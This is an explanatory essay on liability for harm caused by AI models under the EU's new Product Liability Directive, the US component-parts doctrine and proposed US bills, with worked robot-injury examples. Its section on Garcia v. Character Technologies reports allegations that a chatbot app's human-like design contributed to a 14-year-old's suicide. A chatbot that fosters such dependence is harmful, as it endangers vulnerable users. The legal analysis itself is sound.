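The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December.) A robot that its maker supplied in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2028.

Software now counts as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that Recital 13 of the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A model alone is not a system under the AI Act, but that matters less under the directive, whose definition of a component covers any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it. Downloaded weights fit that definition. A rented model probably does too, since the definition includes digital services that a product needs for one of its functions.

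A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. This last factor helps a worker whom the robot controller failed to protect.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear any losses its AI agent causes. An applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects would also have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

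### When the model's developer is liable too

The product's manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including any defective component it built in or allowed someone else to build in. If a defective component made the product defective, the component's manufacturer is also liable, and the injured person can claim full compensation from either company.

A component manufacturer has its own defence, which frees it from liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's maker. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model rarely receives such instructions, so it would mostly rely on proving that the defect is attributable to the product's design.

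Any manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak for dropped instructions, which developers already measure, but stronger for a hidden fault that appears only in a particular year.

### Late national laws

All 27 member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known public progress. Some of these countries have probably finished since, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

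The delay matters because one private party normally can't base a claim against another on a directive until a national law puts the directive into effect. An Austrian worker might therefore have to rely on the older law, and lawyers disputed whether software was a product under that law.

National laws will also differ on a few points. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. If a model had a fault that no known test could reveal, someone injured by it could therefore win compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

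### The US component-parts doctrine

American product liability is mostly state law, and many states follow a similar rule on components. A supplier is liable for harm from the finished product if either the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration made the product defective.

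The rule protects a supplier of sound, general-purpose parts. A company that sells ordinary electric motors cannot check every machine that contains one. If it were liable for its customers' designs, it would have to charge all of them for the mistakes of a few.

Cooperating with a manufacturer does not by itself count as substantial participation in integrating a component. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, a Florida federal court held that a supplier had not substantially participated merely by designing car seats with the car maker. The court observed that most components have to work inside a finished product.

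### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was an early test of whether a company that helped create a language model could be liable for another company's app.

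According to Garcia's complaint, the founders had worked on a chatbot model, LaMDA, at Google. Google declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with cloud computing. In August 2024 it rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model.

Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The defendants argued that the app was a service. Conway answered that an app can be a product, although courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. She relied partly on a Florida ruling about the Lyft taxi app, which had allegedly distracted a driver. Garcia could therefore sue over design choices, such as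 the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the chatbots expressed.

Conway reasoned that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, that the underlying model was "initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing. Conway found this enough for a claim that Google had made a component, whose alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, and had substantially participated in integrating it into the app.

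She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the app maker's wrongdoing, and declined to decide at that stage whether the chatbot's output was protected speech.

Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). The law professor Eric Goldman raised a broader objection in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He feared that companies offering language models for others to build on could become strictly liable for the resulting products, and might stop offering them in response.

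Goldman fears broader liability than the doctrine allows, because the doctrine still requires either a defective model or substantial participation in the integration. The ruling is more vulnerable on participation. Renting out processors is very different from deciding how a model should behave inside an app, and the seat designer in *Bearint* had worked more directly on the finished product. Conway had a stronger basis in the alleged transfer of technology.

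Goldman also argues that nobody can separate an app's defects from its ideas, because describing a defect means describing the app's content. This is a serious problem for chatbots, but it hardly affects a robot controller whose only outputs are "person" and "no person".

The case ended before trial. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). CNN's Duffy reported that the agreement included Google and the founders, that the defendants had also settled four other cases, and that the terms were not immediately available. No court therefore decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the model was defective.

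Newer lawsuits may not settle the question either. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. But OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model inside it, so a court can hold it liable without separating the two.

### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* records that senators introduced the bill in September 2025 and sent it to the Judiciary Committee. Developers would be liable for defective design, missing warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. They would be liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they had taken "all possible care", according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

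The bill also covers deployers, who use or operate an AI product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that a deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the deployer could ask to leave the lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

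The categories of developer and deployer fit the robot awkwardly, because three companies are involved. The factory is a deployer and the model's maker is a developer. The robot's maker is probably also a developer, since it has built an AI system. If a court treated the robot's maker as a deployer instead, that company might leave the case, and the model's developer would face the worker alone. EU law never lets the product's maker leave the case in this way.

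Other proposals focus on AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability when agents hack computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

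### One injury and two possible faults

Suppose a robot arm breaks a worker's shoulder in 2027, causing a loss of 300,000 euros or dollars. The machinery maker built the arm's controller on model weights downloaded from a commercial developer. In many places, a compensation scheme replaces the worker's right to sue the employer, so a claim against the manufacturers may be the only way to recover the full loss.

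In the first version of the accident, the model omitted the rule about people half hidden behind a pallet. In the second, the model recognised the worker, but the maker had fitted a cheaper computer that took 1.2 seconds to return the result.

| Fault | Robot maker, EU and US | Model developer, EU | Model developer, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model drops a rule | Liable | Liable if the model was defective, unless it proves a defence | Liable if the model was defective |
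| The computer is too slow | Liable | Not liable | Liable only if it took a substantial part in the integration |

The slow computer is the easy case because the model worked properly and publishing weights does not count as participating in the robot's design. An American developer could become liable if its engineers helped choose the computer. That risk gives developers a reason to avoid advising product makers, even when the advice would make the product safer.

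The dropped rule is harder, because a court would first have to decide how reliable a general-purpose model should be. If the developer had stated publicly that its model reliably follows up to 15 conditions and the robot maker used 12, the worker could argue convincingly that the model was defective. If the maker used 40, the developer could blame the robot's design. The developer could also argue that nobody should rely on a language model to protect people without a separate scanner.

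In the EU, a developer could still be liable to an injured person even if its licence forbids safety-critical uses, because companies cannot exclude that liability by contract. Courts do take a clear warning into account when they consider how safe people could expect a product to be, but a developer that advertises its model for robots could hardly rely on a prohibition in the small print.

### What liability adds to checks before sale

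Liability covers faults that the AI Act leaves out. A person harmed by a model's failure to follow a list of rules can claim even if the failure is not a systemic risk and the product is not on a list of high-risk machines. For example, a lathe operator who loses a hand after bad advice from the machine's AI interface can claim under the new directive.

The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to install corrections. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the cause was a software update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. If the developer publishes a corrected model and the robot's manufacturer never installs it, the manufacturer may have to pay for the resulting injuries.

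John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, thinks strict liability could do more harm than good. Courts see the person an AI system injured but not the people it helped, so they may discourage systems that are beneficial overall. The concern is reasonable for a triage assistant that makes fewer mistakes than nurses do. It would be stronger if companies had to pay for every injury, but under the laws described here they are liable only if there was a defect.

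### Proving which layer failed

In the EU, the injured worker does not need to know whether the model or the computer failed, because the robot's maker is liable for both. The worker must prove only that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court will presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. It can also presume a defect or the causal link if the worker shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

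The cause matters more in many American states, where each defendant pays only its own share. If a jury there assigned 30% of the blame to the model's developer and 70% to a robot maker that had gone bankrupt, the worker would receive $90,000 of the $300,000. A Senate discussion draft from March 2026 would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

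Engineers can look for the cause by replaying the recorded scene with one thing changed at a time. The figures below are invented.

| Set-up | Failures in 1,000 replays |
|---|---|
| As on the day of the accident | 60 |
| Faster computer | 60 |
| Rules split into short lists | 2 |
| Newer model, original list | 1 |

These results rule out the computer as a cause, but not the model or the design, since changing either would have prevented almost every failure. An experiment can show that both mattered, but whether the defect is "attributable" to the design is a legal judgement about what each company should have done.

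Fine-tuning also makes it hard to assign liability. Suppose the original model drops the rule about infants in 2% of cases and the triage company's tuned version drops it in 6%. If tuning only adds failures, a third of the tuned version's failures would have happened anyway. But a court that decides each case by what is more likely than not would blame the tuning every time, because the chance that it caused the failure is two-thirds. If 30 infants were injured, about ten of the injuries would be due to the original model, and its developer might pay for none of them.

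Evidence about the original model may also be hard to get. The directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, and a court will presume a defect if the defendant refuses. A worker who sues only the robot's maker gets only the evidence the maker has. A worker who also sues the developer might obtain the developer's test results, which the AI Act does not clearly entitle product makers to see.

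### Contracts that move the loss

After paying the worker, the robot's maker can seek reimbursement from the developer under national law, though their contract may prevent this. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of €24,000, the maker bears the other €276,000 even if the model alone caused the harm. The worker loses nothing unless the maker is insolvent, and even then can claim against the developer. But the cap gives the developer much less reason to correct the model.

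The directive expressly allows a small software supplier to have its customer waive the right to reimbursement, which protects a start-up from a claim that could put it out of business. For larger suppliers, the directive leaves such terms to national law, and a large developer can often dictate them. The AI LEAD Act would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable between developers and deployers. That would preserve more of the developer's incentive to prevent harm, but it would expose small developers to claims they might not survive.

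### Small losses and free models

People rarely sue over small losses. The new directive abolishes the old €500 deduction for property damage, as Januschewsky notes, but a €400 claim is still not worth pursuing if a lawyer costs €3,000. If one model caused a total of ten such losses a month across 50 products, it would do €48,000 of damage a year without anyone suing. Someone can bring a claim on behalf of several injured people, but must first discover that their different products contain the same model.

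It is even harder to hold anyone liable for the hiring tool, because a rejected applicant has no injury that the directive covers. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for discrimination, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament's Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act can lead to fines and corrections, but it does not compensate the applicant.

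Free models leave a different gap, because the new directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published the robot's model on those terms, the robot's maker would have to pay for the model's defects with nobody to reimburse it under the directive. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers has a weaker claim to the exclusion, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. Courts will have to decide which free releases count as commercial. Until they do, a robot maker that chooses a free model should assume that it will bear the loss alone, and buy insurance or add a separate scanner.
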